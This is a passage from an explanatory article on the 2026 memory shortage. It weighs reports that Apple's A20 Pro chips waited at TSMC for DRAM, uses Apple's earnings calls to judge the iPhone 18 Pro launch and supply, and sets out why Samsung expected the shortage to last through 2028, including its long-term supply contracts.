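| $30,000 wafer, 120 mm² chip, 70% yield | $81 | 12.3 million |
| A19 share of an assumed $400 phone, plus 30% | $96 | 10.4 million |
| $280 per chip, China Times via Wccftech | $280 | 3.6 million |

The $280 chip price in the last row is hard to believe. At $30,000 a wafer, it would mean TSMC was getting only 107 good processors from each wafer, about a sixth of the 640 that might fit. Culpan's sources described good yields, and Morgan Stanley's estimate is also far below $280. A range of 10–17 million chips is more reasonable.

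The calculation assumes the $1 billion is the price Apple pays, but it could be what TSMC spent making the wafers, since companies normally value inventory at cost. In that case, the same sum would cover more chips. If production cost half the selling price, for example, the range would double to about 20–34 million, which seems too many to have been sitting unused before a launch.

### Is that a lot of iPhones?

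Apple shipped more than 245 million iPhones in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, or about 61 million a quarter. The launch quarter is normally the busiest. If Apple ships 80 million phones in that quarter, 10–17 million chips would supply 13–21% of them. Pu estimated production at 59 million phones in the first three months of 2026, a quieter period, iClarified reported.

Those totals include every iPhone, but only the expensive new models use the A20 Pro. According to Culpan's sources, Apple planned to make about 200 million phones over the life of the iPhone 18 generation. Under 10% would be the foldable model, which reporters then called the Ultra and Apple launched as the Duo, and the rest would be split evenly between Pro and standard phones. Wccftech reported that Pu expected the foldable phone to use the A20 Pro too. That would mean 100–110 million phones with this processor, or about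 2 million a week over a year, so the chips at TSMC would be enough for five to eight weeks of average production.

Nobody suggested that the wafers were lost. Losing that many phones would have ruined the launch, but if DRAM had arrived within a week or two, most of the processors could still have been in phones by late September or October.

The comparison also makes the $1 billion figure look less strange. A processor takes months to pass through the factory, and Apple needs tens of millions for the autumn, so TSMC must have well over $1 billion of Apple chips in production in the weeks before any iPhone launch. It would be unusual, though, for that much to be held up after leaving the wafer factory.

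### Did the wafers really pile up?

Some coverage treated TSMC's accounts as support for Culpan. TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said on the July earnings call that days of inventory had risen by seven to 87, "primarily due to the ramp of N2 technology". The figure, which measures how long a company's stock would last at its current rate of sales, had been 76 a year earlier. TechSpot thought the rise was consistent with partly processed chips waiting in the pipeline.

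张's *台积电积压10亿美元苹果处理器订单* sets out three reasons Kuo gave to doubt this. TSMC's inventory days usually rise when it begins volume production on a new process, as they did with the two previous generations. The total includes raw materials, spare parts and finished goods as well as half-made processors. And AMD and MediaTek, as well as Apple, are building up stocks of N2 chips.

All three objections are sound. N2 brought in only about 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter, so the company was at the stage where it starts many wafers and sells few. The accounts end on 30 June, more than a month before Culpan's report, so they cannot show what inventory TSMC held in August. Huang would probably have said the same thing whether or not Apple was short of DRAM.

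Kuo also argues that Apple sets its processor production at least three months ahead, based on how much memory it expects to have, as iPhone in Canada's *Ming-Chi Kuo Refutes Claims of Massive Apple Chip Bottleneck* (2026) reported. Apple would gain nothing by paying TSMC for processors it could not complete. MacRumors' *Apple Cutting Back 2026 Hardware Shipments Due to Memory Shortage* (2026) quotes Kuo as saying that "such a dramatic development would be unusual" between two companies that coordinate so closely.

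This is a strong reason to think that Apple did not plan to stockpile wafers, but a weaker reason to think that they did not pile up by accident. Suppose Apple ordered wafers in April for memory due in July, and the memory came late or in smaller amounts than expected. TSMC would already have started the wafers, and stopping halfway would have helped nobody. Such a mismatch is possible because Kuo's three-month lead leaves time for deliveries to change, especially in a market as tight as that of 2026. Kuo did say that there had been no wait for memory, but he based this on "industry checks", whose sources are as anonymous as Culpan's.

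Apple's own comments do not settle why the chips were waiting. Its chief financial officer, Kevan Parekh, warned that supply problems would get significantly worse in the July–September quarter for the iPhone, Mac and iPad. Tim Cook mainly blamed a lack of advanced processors, according to 张, and said that Apple had underestimated demand. His explanation probably has little bearing on the A20 Pro, because most of what Apple sold in that quarter used older chips. It therefore need not conflict with Culpan, whose sources described plenty of processors and no memory.

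Culpan and Kuo agree on more than the headlines suggested. Both reported that Apple could not get as much DRAM as it wanted, and Kuo added that Apple had cut its hardware shipment plans for the year. That part is well supported. Some A20 Pro wafers probably also waited for memory at some point, since TSMC was starting a new packaging process while DRAM was arriving irregularly. The $1 billion figure comes from a single anonymous source. It has drawn one well-informed denial, and nothing published since has independently confirmed it.

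### Why was Apple short of DRAM?

Apple is one of the world's largest buyers of mobile DRAM and can pay more than most phone makers. In the spring, Wccftech's *Daishin Securities* relayed a Korean broker's claim that Apple was hoarding memory to keep it from competitors and had raised its iPhone shipment target to 240 million. Chinese phone makers then began stockpiling memory.

The reports that Apple was hoarding memory in April and scrambling for it in August could both be partly true, though they are hard to reconcile. Apple was selling more phones than it had planned. Pu had raised the first-quarter estimate from 56 million to 59 million phones because of demand for the iPhone 17, and each additional phone used DRAM. Memory bought for those models would also have been of limited use if the A20 Pro needs a different type of package.

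That second problem would have made Apple's usual remedies less effective. PhoneArena reported that the new packaging requires months of coordination between the memory supplier and Apple's chip designers. A company that needs ordinary DDR5 modules can buy them from a distributor at the spot price, but Apple had to wait for the few suppliers that had already qualified their chips. CXMT could not have qualified its chips in time for September.

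Culpan reported that Apple "leans heavily on Micron" and buys smaller amounts from SK Hynix and Samsung. But PhoneArena describes Apple as splitting its orders among all three, and says Samsung and SK Hynix have coordinated with it for years. A Korean newspaper cited by TrendForce reported that Apple had depended on Samsung and then added SK Hynix and Kioxia. Kioxia makes NAND flash, so that report covers storage as well as DRAM. TechInsights found SK Hynix memory in the iPhone 17e it took apart.

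None of these sources gives percentages. A supplier's share could easily differ between models, so Culpan may be right about the iPhone 18 Pro even if Samsung or SK Hynix supplies more of the memory for other iPhones.

If Apple did depend mostly on Micron, it had chosen the smallest of the three large memory makers, which was already falling well short of demand in December 2025. Tom's Hardware reported that Micron and its rivals had sold their DRAM and HBM capacity through 2027, partly under long-term agreements. A buyer that needed more memory in August 2026 could get only what other buyers had left.

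Apple seems to have had less protection of this kind than its size would suggest. It had bought DRAM under very favourable long-term contracts, according to Wccftech's *Apple Has Secured Access To NAND Through Q1 2026*, and memory makers wanted to bring those prices closer to the spot market. Morgan Stanley expected Apple to secure its DRAM only through the first quarter of 2026, at prices more than 50% higher than in the previous quarter. If so, Apple was negotiating for its autumn phones when cloud providers were already reserving supply years ahead. The terms it reached after March are not public.

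The price of memory can hardly have been the main obstacle. Sohail reported, citing Kuo, that Apple was paying about $70 for 12 GB of LPDDR5X, 230% more than at the start of 2025. That figure may be out of date, since 12 GB would cost about $182 at Counterpoint's average DRAM price for the third quarter. The memory may therefore have been worth more than the processor, but the iPhone 18 Pro starts at $1,199, and Apple would lose far more by not selling the phone than by overpaying for the memory.

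Apple was missing only a small share of the industry's memory. At 12 GB per phone, 10–17 million phones would need 125–205 million gigabytes. Dividing TrendForce's third-quarter DRAM revenue by Counterpoint's average price suggests that the industry sold about 12.7 billion gigabytes, so Apple's missing chips would have been 1–1.6% of the total. But memory makers could not simply divert server DRAM to Apple in August, because any extra LPDDR5X for the launch would have had to come from wafers started months earlier.

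### Will the standard iPhone 18 avoid the problem?

Apple was reportedly planning to release the standard iPhone 18 in early 2027, with a processor called the A20. According to early reports, this chip would move to WMCM along with the A20 Pro. TrendForce's *Apple Reportedly to Bring WMCM Packaging to A20 Series* (2025) reported this in December 2025, citing a leaker on Weibo.

Later reports said the A20 would stay with InFO packaging instead of moving to WMCM. Wccftech's *Apple A20 Chip Likely To Miss Out On New WMCM Packaging Tech* attributed the change to the DRAM shortage, and TweakTown's *Apple A20 chip to skip TSMC's WMCM tech amid DRAM shortages* traced the claim to a single tipster's post on X. Apple has not confirmed it, and nobody can check it until the phone is on sale.

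Apple would gain time by going back to InFO, because TSMC could finish the processors before the memory was added, and memory makers could supply a type of package they already know how to make. Keeping the older method would also be cheaper for a lower-priced phone. It would not save any memory, since a standard iPhone 18 needs the same amount of DRAM whether the memory chip is on top of the processor or next to it.

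Limited packaging capacity could be another reason. According to 9to5Mac, Pu expected TSMC to process up to 50,000 WMCM wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 110,000–120,000 by the end of 2027. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands WMCM Packaging for Apple* (2026) also reported that capacity might more than double by 2027. While capacity was still growing, Apple may have preferred to reserve it for the Pro and foldable phones, and might have done so even if DRAM had been plentiful.

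## Did the shortage delay the iPhone 18 Pro?

The shortage does not seem to have delayed the launch of the iPhone 18 Pro. Apple introduced the phone on 9 September 2026, at the usual time of year, and began selling it later that month. Some A20 Pro wafers probably did wait at TSMC for the memory needed to finish the chips, although the reported $1 billion figure is unconfirmed. Whether buyers had to wait for delivery depends on how many phones Apple could supply in the autumn, which its executives discussed on earnings calls on 30 July and 2 November.

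### What did Apple blame in July?

On the July call, Apple forecast that revenue would grow by 9–11% in the September quarter (July to September), down from 16% in the June quarter (transcript in Snell, 2026, *One last time, this is Tim*). Kevan Parekh, the chief financial officer, attributed the slowdown to exchange rates, which he expected to take about 2.5 percentage points off growth compared with the June quarter, and to supply constraints on the iPhone, Mac and iPad, which he expected to get significantly worse.

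Parekh did not put a dollar figure on the constraints, but he said the two factors together accounted for nearly all of the slowdown. The midpoint of the forecast was 10%, six points below the June quarter's growth, so the extra constraints would account for about 3.5 of those points. Apple's revenue was about $102.5 billion in the same quarter of 2025, so 3.5 points is roughly $3.6 billion across the three products. This estimate covers only the increase in constraints since the June quarter, when Apple was already short of Macs and, to a lesser extent, iPhones and iPads.

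On his last call as chief executive, Tim Cook blamed Apple's product shortages on a lack of processors. He called advanced nodes, the manufacturing processes used for Apple's main chips, "the primary supply constraint now". He said the root cause was Apple's own forecast, because iPhone revenue had grown by 22% and Mac revenue by 29%, far more than the company expected. Apple had met some of that demand by "pulling supply ahead", or taking parts earlier than planned, but Cook warned that it could only do this to a limited extent.

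He discussed memory mostly as a cost. Apple had paid significantly more for it in the June quarter than in the March quarter and expected to pay more again. Cook called this "a hundred-year flood on the memory pricing". Shrivastava (2026) also treated the supply limits and the cost of memory as separate problems in *Apple postQ*, an analysis for S&P Global.

But Cook did not say that Apple had all the memory it needed. An analyst asked whether Apple wanted more memory suppliers to secure its supply or to limit costs. Cook replied that having more than the three main suppliers would help with supply and perhaps with prices, and that Apple was "evaluating all options". Another analyst asked about product prices and whether Apple would sign multi-year agreements with its suppliers, and Cook answered only the part about prices.

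A week later, Culpan reported that there were plenty of A20 Pro wafers but too little DRAM. This need not contradict Cook, who was mostly talking about older processors. Apple's comments in November support this reading. Snell (2026), in *He admit it!*, noted that the start of 2-nanometre production for the A20 Pro and the M6, a new Mac processor, had taken pressure off the older manufacturing processes.

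That makes Culpan's claim about the wafers more credible, since the older processes were apparently the ones in short supply. It does not confirm his claim about memory, and Cook did not name memory in July as a limit on how many iPhones Apple could build.

### Did the phone go on sale late?

Apple held its event on 9 September, the same date on which it introduced the iPhone 17 in 2025. Michael Parekh's newsletter article *Apple's Record Quarter as the Ternus Era Unfolds* (2026) cites CNBC as counting eight days of iPhone 18 Pro sales before the quarter closed on 26 September. That points to a release on Friday 18 September, nine days after the event. The iPhone 17 went on sale ten days after its event.

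If TSMC was waiting for DRAM in early August, enough arrived for Apple to begin sales on time. Apple could have kept to that date with far fewer phones than it wanted, so the date is weak evidence of how many it had.

The iPhone 18 Pro starts at $1,199, $100 (9%) more than the iPhone 17 Pro did at launch. TrendForce had expected the cost of the Pro's parts to rise by nearly 40%. If the parts in an iPhone 17 Pro cost $500, the new phone's would cost almost $200 more, about twice the price increase. The higher price probably also shortened the queue a little by putting some buyers off.

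The standard iPhone 18 and a new iPhone Air are due in the first half of 2027, according to a Bloomberg report that Michael Parekh cites. Apple released their predecessors, the iPhone 17 and the first Air, alongside the Pro models in September 2025. The shortage probably didn't cause the later timing, because Ming-Chi Kuo had already described the split schedule in May 2025, before the steepest rises in memory prices.

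The folding iPhone Duo is a less clear case. Apple announced it on 9 September, but Michael Parekh writes that it reached buyers almost a month after the quarter closed, which means late October. *Apple outpaces sales expectations* (Herrera, 2026) refers to the Duo's "September launch", which must mean the announcement.

A gap of about six weeks between announcement and sale does not by itself indicate a problem. In 2017, Apple announced the iPhone X on 12 September and started selling it on 3 November. A folding phone also needs a new kind of screen and a hinge, and either could have delayed production. If the Duo uses the A20 Pro, as the analyst Jeff Pu expected, a shortage of memory for that chip should have affected the iPhone 18 Pro too. Apple might have given the available chips to the Pro first, but the release dates alone don't show whether it did.

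### Did buyers have to wait longer?

Some Duo buyers did have to wait. On 2 November, AppleInsider's *Apple still can't meet iPhone Duo demand* (2026) reported that John Ternus, who had succeeded Cook in September, would not say when Apple would make enough Duos. 东方财富网's *苹果财报会实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the earnings call, likewise reported that Apple could not predict when supply would meet demand. Neither report attributes the Duo shortage to memory, and strong demand for a new kind of phone may be enough to explain it.

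Culpan's sources had expected online waiting times for the iPhone 18 Pro to lengthen quickly and shops to run out. Ternus said on the November call that iPhone revenue had grown despite supply constraints, so Apple could not deliver every iPhone people wanted to buy that quarter. But his statement covers thirteen weeks and every model, including the iPhone 17 in the summer, when processors were the main problem. It does not show how long someone who ordered a Pro in September had to wait.

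Delivery estimates in Apple's online store measure this more directly, but they are easy to misread. Estimates for popular new iPhones often slip by several weeks soon after orders open, even when parts are plentiful, because Apple cannot build enough phones in advance to meet initial demand. A three-week wait in late September would be fairly ordinary. A similar wait in November, or one much longer than on the same day a year earlier, would be better evidence of a shortage.

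By November, the new processor capacity was easing Apple's supply constraints, but the company still could not make enough products to meet demand. Sabih Khan, its chief operating officer, blamed "less flexibility in the supply chain", according to Snell. Khan expected Macs and iPads to remain in short supply through the December quarter, a shortage that 东方财富网 attributed mainly to a lack of memory.

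In July, by contrast, Cook had named processors as the main limit on production and treated memory as a growing expense. By November, processors were easier to get, and Apple acknowledged that memory was limiting how many Macs and iPads it could build. Kuo and Culpan had both reported in August that Apple could not get all the DRAM it wanted, and Apple's statements on the November call support that general claim.

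Apple did not single out the iPhone 18 Pro as a product that would be short of memory in the December quarter. It may have given its phones priority for memory. At starting prices, an iPhone 18 Pro (12 GB) brings in about $100 of revenue per gigabyte of DRAM, compared with $81 for a basic MacBook Air (16 GB). Apple can ask its suppliers months ahead to make more memory for phones and less for laptops. If it did, waits for Macs and iPads grew longer partly because memory went to iPhones instead.

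### How did the results compare with Apple's forecast?

Apple (2026) reported record September-quarter revenue of $114.5 billion, up 12% from a year earlier. iPhone revenue rose 17.5% to $57.6 billion, just over half the total (Voorhees, 2026, *Apple Reports Q4 2026 Revenue of $114.5 Billion*). For the December quarter, Apple forecast growth of 7–10%, still limited by supply (Evans, 2026, *Apple Q4 financials*).

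The table compares these figures with Apple's July forecast. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of making products and providing services. Refunds of US import tariffs raised Apple's margin for two quarters, so the last row excludes the refunds.

| Measure | June quarter, result | September quarter, July forecast | September quarter, result | December quarter, November forecast |
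|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in total revenue | 16% | 9–11% | 11.7% | 7–10% |
| Growth in iPhone revenue | 22% | mid-teens | 17.5% | – |
| Gross margin | 50.1% | 47–48% | 47.9% | 45–46% |
| Gross margin without tariff refunds | about 48.1% | about 46–47% | about 46.9% | 45–46% |

Revenue was about $1.7 billion above the midpoint of the forecast. Apple may have obtained more parts than it expected in July or earned more from each device. The revenue figures are consistent with either explanation.

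Herrera noted that the September quarter's margin was near the top of Apple's range and higher than the 47.2% of a year earlier. But without the refunds, the margin fell from 49.3% in the March quarter to about 46.9% six months later. On revenue of $114.5 billion, that 2.4-point drop equals about $2.7 billion.

Kevan Parekh said in July that the rising cost of memory accounted for more than the entire fall in Apple's margin between the March and June quarters, and more than the entire further fall he was forecasting. Other changes partly offset that cost, including lower prices for some other parts and sales of more profitable products. Apple was also still using memory it had bought earlier at lower prices.

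The forecast for the December quarter implies another drop of about 2.4 points at the midpoint. About one point of that comes from the end of the tariff refunds. Memory is probably the main cause of the remaining 1.4 or so, but Evans also lists the cost of introducing Siri AI, the new version of Apple's assistant, which runs partly in data centres. Snell oversimplifies by attributing the whole drop to memory, and Snell's own notes quote Parekh as saying that the cost of Siri AI would affect gross margin.

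Apple expects memory prices to keep rising into 2027. *Apple's Q4 2026 Results* (Tsai, 2026) quotes coverage in which Ternus called the price increases "unprecedented". Cook warned in July that Apple would benefit less from cheaper inventory after September.

Ternus also said that Apple's manufacturing purchase obligations had grown by $33 billion in the quarter. These are commitments to buy parts in the future, and they can grow because each part costs more, because Apple wants more parts, or because it is ordering further ahead. Snell describes the increase as inflation in Apple's bills, while 东方财富网 describes it as building up supplies. All three causes probably contributed, and Apple had good reason to commit earlier after struggling to get components all summer.

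### Why don't record sales prove that supply was ample?

Apple's revenue depends on how many phones it delivers, so its sales can grow by 17% even during a serious shortage. In a hypothetical example, 6 million people order a new iPhone in September 2025 and all of them receive it that month. A year later, 10 million order one, but Apple can deliver only 7 million. Sales rise by 17% to a record while 3 million buyers are still waiting.

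The September quarter is also a poor test of the iPhone 18 Pro because the phone was on sale for only about eight of the quarter's 91 days. Older phones must have brought in much of the $57.6 billion, and Apple had bought parts for many of them before the summer. Still, The Irish Times' *Apple forecasts margin drop in holiday quarter as rising memory costs bite* (2026) credited early demand for the Pro models, along with higher prices, for helping sales. The iPhone 17 family was on sale for about as many days in the September quarter of 2025, and that launch also included the standard iPhone and the Air. Apple beat the 2025 quarter with fewer new models, which suggests that it had at least a reasonable number of Pros to sell.

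Higher prices raise revenue even if Apple sells no more devices. The Wall Street Journal credited them with much of the quarter's growth, according to Michael Parekh. The effect was probably smaller for iPhones than for Macs, because Apple did not raise US iPhone prices until 9 September, while the Mac increases applied for nearly the whole quarter. Apple no longer publishes unit sales, so outsiders have to guess. Apple sold about 12% more iPhones than a year earlier if the average revenue per iPhone rose by 5%, or about 7% more if it rose by 10%.

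iPad sales are a clearer sign of trouble. Revenue from the iPad fell by 10% even though Apple raised the starting prices of the main US models by 20–29% in June. If the average price rose by 20%, Apple sold about a quarter fewer iPads. According to Michael Parekh, Ternus blamed supply constraints and a difficult comparison with 2025. The higher prices must also have put some people off, but revenue alone doesn't show how many buyers refused to pay and how many found nothing in stock.

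Apple's inventories rose to $14.5 billion at the end of the quarter from $5.7 billion a year earlier, which Evans attributes to preparations for new products. The increase doesn't show that Apple had enough of every part, because a company that lacks one chip can accumulate the parts that go with it. The total would also include any Duos that Apple had built for October, and memory, which had become much more expensive. The A20 Pro wafers that Culpan described would normally count as TSMC's inventory until TSMC had finished them, so his $1 billion figure can't be confirmed or refuted from Apple's accounts.

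### What would show that Apple lost sales?

A late delivery usually moves a sale into the next quarter. Someone who ordered an iPhone 18 Pro in September and received it in October still paid Apple. Apple loses the sale only if the buyer switches brands, keeps an old phone for another year or buys a cheaper model, and even a cheaper iPhone brings Apple some of the money.

Apple could provide the best estimate, because it knows how many orders customers cancelled. It gave a similar figure in October 2021, when Cook said that supply constraints had cost the company about $6 billion in the previous quarter. The closest equivalent for 2026 is the $3.6 billion implied by the July forecast, but that was a prediction, it included Macs and iPads, and it did not distinguish postponed sales from lost ones.

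Results for the December quarter, which Apple normally publishes in late January, should help show whether Apple mainly postponed sales. If it did, iPhone revenue should be strong as buyers on the waiting list receive their phones. Weak revenue would be harder to interpret, since Apple expects supply to limit that quarter too. Falling delivery times would be the most useful additional evidence. If phones became available immediately and sales stayed weak, the missing buyers had probably gone elsewhere or had never existed.

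Data on rival brands could then show whether Apple lost sales to them. The signs would be that a competitor's expensive phones sold unusually well where iPhone waits were longest, and that mobile operators saw more customers switching away from the iPhone. A rival's growth alone would not be enough evidence. In China, Huawei's shipments grew 17.3% in the third quarter, but Apple's revenue in Greater China also rose 21%. Apple's figure was more than $1 billion below analysts' forecasts, according to Michael Parekh, but those forecasts may have been too high.

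Apple probably lost few iPhone 18 Pro sales outright. iPhone owners have apps, accessories and subscriptions that make switching inconvenient, and most can keep their old phone for a few more weeks. Many competitors were also short of memory and raising prices, so impatient buyers had no obvious bargain elsewhere. Apple was more likely to lose Mac and iPad sales, because it expected both to stay scarce through the Christmas season, and a school or company that needs laptops by a certain date may buy whatever is available.

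## Why did Samsung say the shortage would last through 2028?

On Samsung's earnings call of 30 July 2026, Jaejune Kim, who heads sales and marketing for its memory business, told analysts that the shortage would be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and would last through 2028. News outlets reported his warning the same day, and it was still circulating in August. In November 2026, Apple warned that memory would keep getting more expensive into 2027.

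Kim had made part of this forecast three months earlier. On Samsung's first-quarter earnings call, he said that the orders customers had already placed for 2027 pointed to a wider gap between supply and demand than in 2026, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail (2026). In July he extended the forecast to 2028 and said it was hard to judge anything later.

### What were Samsung's reasons?

According to Stock Alarm's transcript of the July call, Kim began with demand, saying that AI agents were greatly increasing the amount of text that models process and that AI companies needed more computing than the big cloud providers could rent them. Some had turned to "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. The neoclouds were ordering servers, and the server manufacturers needed memory. Some AI developers had also approached Samsung directly. Demand from phone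 and PC makers was softening as they raised their prices, but Kim said the growth in server orders more than made up for it.

He also expected unfilled orders from 2026 to carry over into 2027. Suppose customers want 110 units of memory in 2026 and the makers can deliver only 100. In 2027, output rises to 115 and customers want 125 for that year's projects. The gap would be 10, or 20 if customers still want the units they missed in 2026. How much carries over depends on the customer. A company building a data centre will probably still need the memory a year later, while someone who gave up on buying a laptop may never buy one.

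Kim thought supply was unlikely to increase significantly through 2028 because new factories take more than three years to begin production. Samsung had very little stock to sell in the meantime. It expected to ship only about 5% more DRAM, measured in bits, in the third quarter than in the second.

The exact end date is not certain, because Samsung's executives answered questions in Korean and the English translations differ. The transcript reads "through 2028", while Reuters reported that Samsung expected shortages to extend "into 2028". A shortage that ended in the spring of 2028 would fit only the second wording. Kim probably meant the whole year, since the transcript uses "through" for both the shortage and the lack of new supply.

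### How much did Samsung earn?

Samsung (2026) reported that its chip division made an operating profit of 89.2 trillion won (about $61.7 billion, by Gangwar's conversion) on revenue of 127.5 trillion won in the second quarter. The margin was 70%, a record for the division, according to *Samsung Sees Chip Shortage Extending To 2028, Touts Long-Term Supply Deals* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle. The whole company's operating profit was 89.5 trillion won. Money Today (2026) noted that this was more than twice its operating profit for all of 2025 and more than Nvidia earned in its latest quarter.

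The table gives Samsung's results in trillions of won and includes the third quarter for comparison. The chip division's 2025 profits are calculated from the reported growth rates.

| | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, whole company | 74.6 | 86.1 | 171.5 | 195.3 |
| Operating profit, whole company | 4.7 | 12.2 | 89.5 | 107.4 |
| Operating profit, chip division | under 0.4 | about 7.0 | 89.2 | 106.5 |
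| Operating profit, mobile and networks | 3.1 | 3.6 | −0.7 | −0.6 |

Reuters reported that Samsung's chip profit had risen more than 250-fold in a year. That is correct but misleading, because the chip division had barely made a profit in the second quarter of 2025. LEDinside's *Samsung Electronics Announces Second Quarter 2025 Results* (2025) attributes that weak result to write-downs of memory inventory and one-off costs from restrictions on exports to China. The whole company's profit rose 19-fold.

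Comparing results with the previous quarter better shows how much Samsung gained from the shortage. The chip division's revenue rose by 56% and its profit by 66%, according to Money Today's *Samsung Electronics Accumulates 168 Trillion Won in Cash…Memory Leads, Foundry Revives* (2026). Revenue therefore grew by about 46 trillion won and profit by about 35 trillion won, so more than three-quarters of the added revenue became profit.

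Most of the gain came from higher prices. Kim said Samsung's average DRAM price had risen about 45% in three months, while shipments grew a little over 10%. NAND flash prices rose nearly 70% and shipments a few per cent.

### Why did its phone business lose money?

Samsung's mobile and network equipment businesses together lost 0.7 trillion won in the second quarter, after earning 3.1 trillion won a year earlier (Gülen, 2025). Gangwar reported that this was the mobile division's first quarterly loss. In its release, Samsung blamed the loss on the cost of components but did not call it the first.

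Profit fell even though revenue from the mobile and network businesses grew by 14% to 33.2 trillion won and Samsung said its Galaxy S26 phones had sold well. The network business's earnings improved, so the fall came from the mobile business. Daniel Araujo, who heads strategic marketing for the mobile division, told analysts that demand for AI servers had caused a shortage of mobile memory and driven up its price.

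Suppose Samsung's chip division supplies the memory for a Galaxy phone, and the price of that memory rises from $60 to $160. The chip division earns $100 more per phone and the phone division earns $100 less, so Samsung as a whole is no better or worse off. Samsung gains when it sells memory to other companies at the higher price, and loses when its phone division buys from an outside supplier.

Samsung's divisions sell enough to each other that it shows in the company's accounts. In the third quarter, the chip division reported revenue of 147.1 trillion won and the consumer device division reported 52.1 trillion. Together they reported 199.2 trillion, more than the company's total of 195.3 trillion, because that total excludes sales between divisions. These internal sales include processors and camera sensors as well as memory.

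Samsung could charge its phone division less for memory, but this would only move profit from its memory division to its phone division. It might also encourage the phone division to build phones that earn Samsung less than it could make by selling their memory to a cloud provider.

Profit at the mobile and network businesses fell by 3.8 trillion won from a year earlier, while the chip division's rose by almost 89 trillion. So Samsung as a whole had little financial reason to want cheaper memory. Araujo also expected Samsung to sell more phones in 2026, even in a shrinking smartphone market, partly by winning customers from rivals that were short of components.

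### What is in a long-term agreement?

On the same call, Kim described the long-term agreements (LTAs) that Samsung was signing with its largest customers. The table compares Kim's disclosures about Samsung's contracts with reports about the wider market. The usual contract length comes from Han's *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (2026), and most of the other terms come from TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026).

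| Term | Samsung's agreements | Wider market |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Five years, with annual talks on adding another | Three to five years |
| Volume | Binding on both sides, amounts secret | Customers secure volumes for years ahead |
| Price | Varies by customer and product | Usually moves with the market |
| Price floor | Yes, for mainstream products | In some agreements |
| Price ceiling | Not mentioned | In some agreements since spring 2026 |
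| Prepayment | Substantial, a quarter already paid by July | In some agreements |
| Penalties | Not mentioned | – |

The annual talks make Samsung's agreements "rolling". A contract signed in July 2026 runs until July 2031. If both sides agree in July 2027 to add a year, it will run until 2032, and the customer will again have five years of supply ahead. If they don't, both still have four years to make other plans.

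With a price floor and ceiling, the buyer and seller share the risk of price changes. Suppose a cloud provider agrees to buy a million gigabytes a year at the market price, but never below $8 or above $20 per gigabyte. If the market price rises to $30, the provider pays $20 and saves $10 million a year. If it falls to $4, the provider pays $8, or $4 million a year more than the market price.

When prices collapse, a customer has a strong incentive to break the agreement and buy elsewhere. Kim said Samsung required prepayments to make the contracts more binding, and Money Today's *Samsung Electronics Finalizes Long-Term Contracts with Five Big Tech Companies* (2026) compares these prepayments to deposits. A deposit penalizes a customer for walking away if the customer forfeits it. Whether Samsung's customers would forfeit their prepayments, and what Samsung owes if it fails to deliver, is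 not public.

Prepayments also help pay for factories. Samsung's cash grew by 48 trillion won in the second quarter to 168 trillion won, which Money Today attributed to record profits and advance payments. Kim said confidentiality agreements prevented him from disclosing how large the prepayments were. Their size can't be inferred from the rise in cash, since most of that money could have come from ordinary sales.

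In return for this security, memory makers give up some profit while prices are rising. Morningstar's *Samsung*, an analysis for investors, put the second-quarter increase in Samsung's DRAM prices at 42%, below the 48% Morningstar had forecast. Morningstar suspected that long-term agreements were the reason. Price ceilings limit profit more directly, and TrendForce said in August that some agreements had them. TrendForce's December estimate that long-term agreements covered nearly half of DRAM purchases is for the whole market, so Samsung's share could be higher or lower.

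### How much of Samsung's capacity do these contracts cover?

By the July call, Samsung had signed long-term contracts with its five largest data-centre customers and was close to agreement with five more large companies that needed memory for AI. Samsung didn't name any of them, but Money Today lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the first five. Kim said that once the pending deals were finished, long-term contracts would "easily" account for 60–70% of Samsung's planned DRAM and NAND capacity.

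Money Today overstated what Kim said when it claimed in a headline that Samsung had secured at least 70% of its capacity. Kim gave 70% as the top of a range, and reaching that range depended on contracts Samsung had not yet signed. The percentage also applied to future capacity. On the third-quarter call in October, Samsung described its target as 60–70% of production capacity in 2030, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중"*. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much of Samsung's 2026 or 2027 output was still for sale.

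Samsung originally meant the range as a limit. Kim said the company planned to keep the remaining 30–40% for customers without long-term contracts and for changes in demand. By July, demand for contracts, including from companies that already had one, was making it difficult to keep that capacity free.

By October, Samsung had completed ten agreements and was negotiating ten more. Phone and car companies had begun making requests too. Existing customers were asking for more memory and longer extensions than Samsung had expected, but it had little capacity to spare.

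### What is left for consumer brands?

Suppose memory makers can produce 100 units and customers want 110, of which cloud providers want 65 and everyone else wants 45. If the makers cut every order by the same proportion, each customer gets about 91% of what it wants. If the cloud providers have contracts for all 65 units, the customers without contracts bear the whole 10-unit shortage and get 35 units, or about 78% of what they want.

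In late October, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cited industry sources who expected DRAM supply from leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. Total production is very unlikely to fall that much, since the makers were earning record profits on every wafer and expanding. The sources probably meant supply to buyers without long-term contracts. For example, if a maker raises the share of its output under contract from 40% to 65%, the share left for other buyers falls from 60% to 35%. Their supply drops by 42% even if total output stays the same.

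Long-term agreements (LTAs) also affect prices for other buyers. TrendForce expected that from the third quarter of 2026, server DRAM prices would rise mainly for customers without LTAs and for memory that LTA customers bought outside their contracts. If price ceilings in LTAs held half of all purchases at their old price, the other half would have to rise by 20–30% to produce the average increase of 10–15% that TrendForce forecast for the fourth quarter. The real difference between the two halves is probably smaller, because some contract prices had not yet reached their ceilings.

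A laptop or phone brand can also ask for an LTA, but it may struggle to afford one. TrendForce's *Memory LTA Outlook* reports that consumer brands are following the cloud providers into these contracts and face strict checks on whether they have enough cash. A brand that makes a few dollars on each phone would have to pay a deposit years in advance and promise to buy memory for models it has not designed. If its phones sold badly, it would still owe Samsung for the memory. Kim said Samsung gave priority to customers that could guarantee their future demand, which is easier for a company planning data centres.

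Cloud providers were already outbidding consumer brands in 2025, and would probably have taken much of the same memory without LTAs. The agreements didn't cause the original shortage for consumer brands, but they make the cloud providers' advantage last longer. They could also help consumer brands eventually, because a memory maker with guaranteed customers takes less risk when it builds a factory. If AI companies later need less memory than they have agreed to buy, some of the extra capacity could go to laptops and phones.

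### How reliable is the warning?

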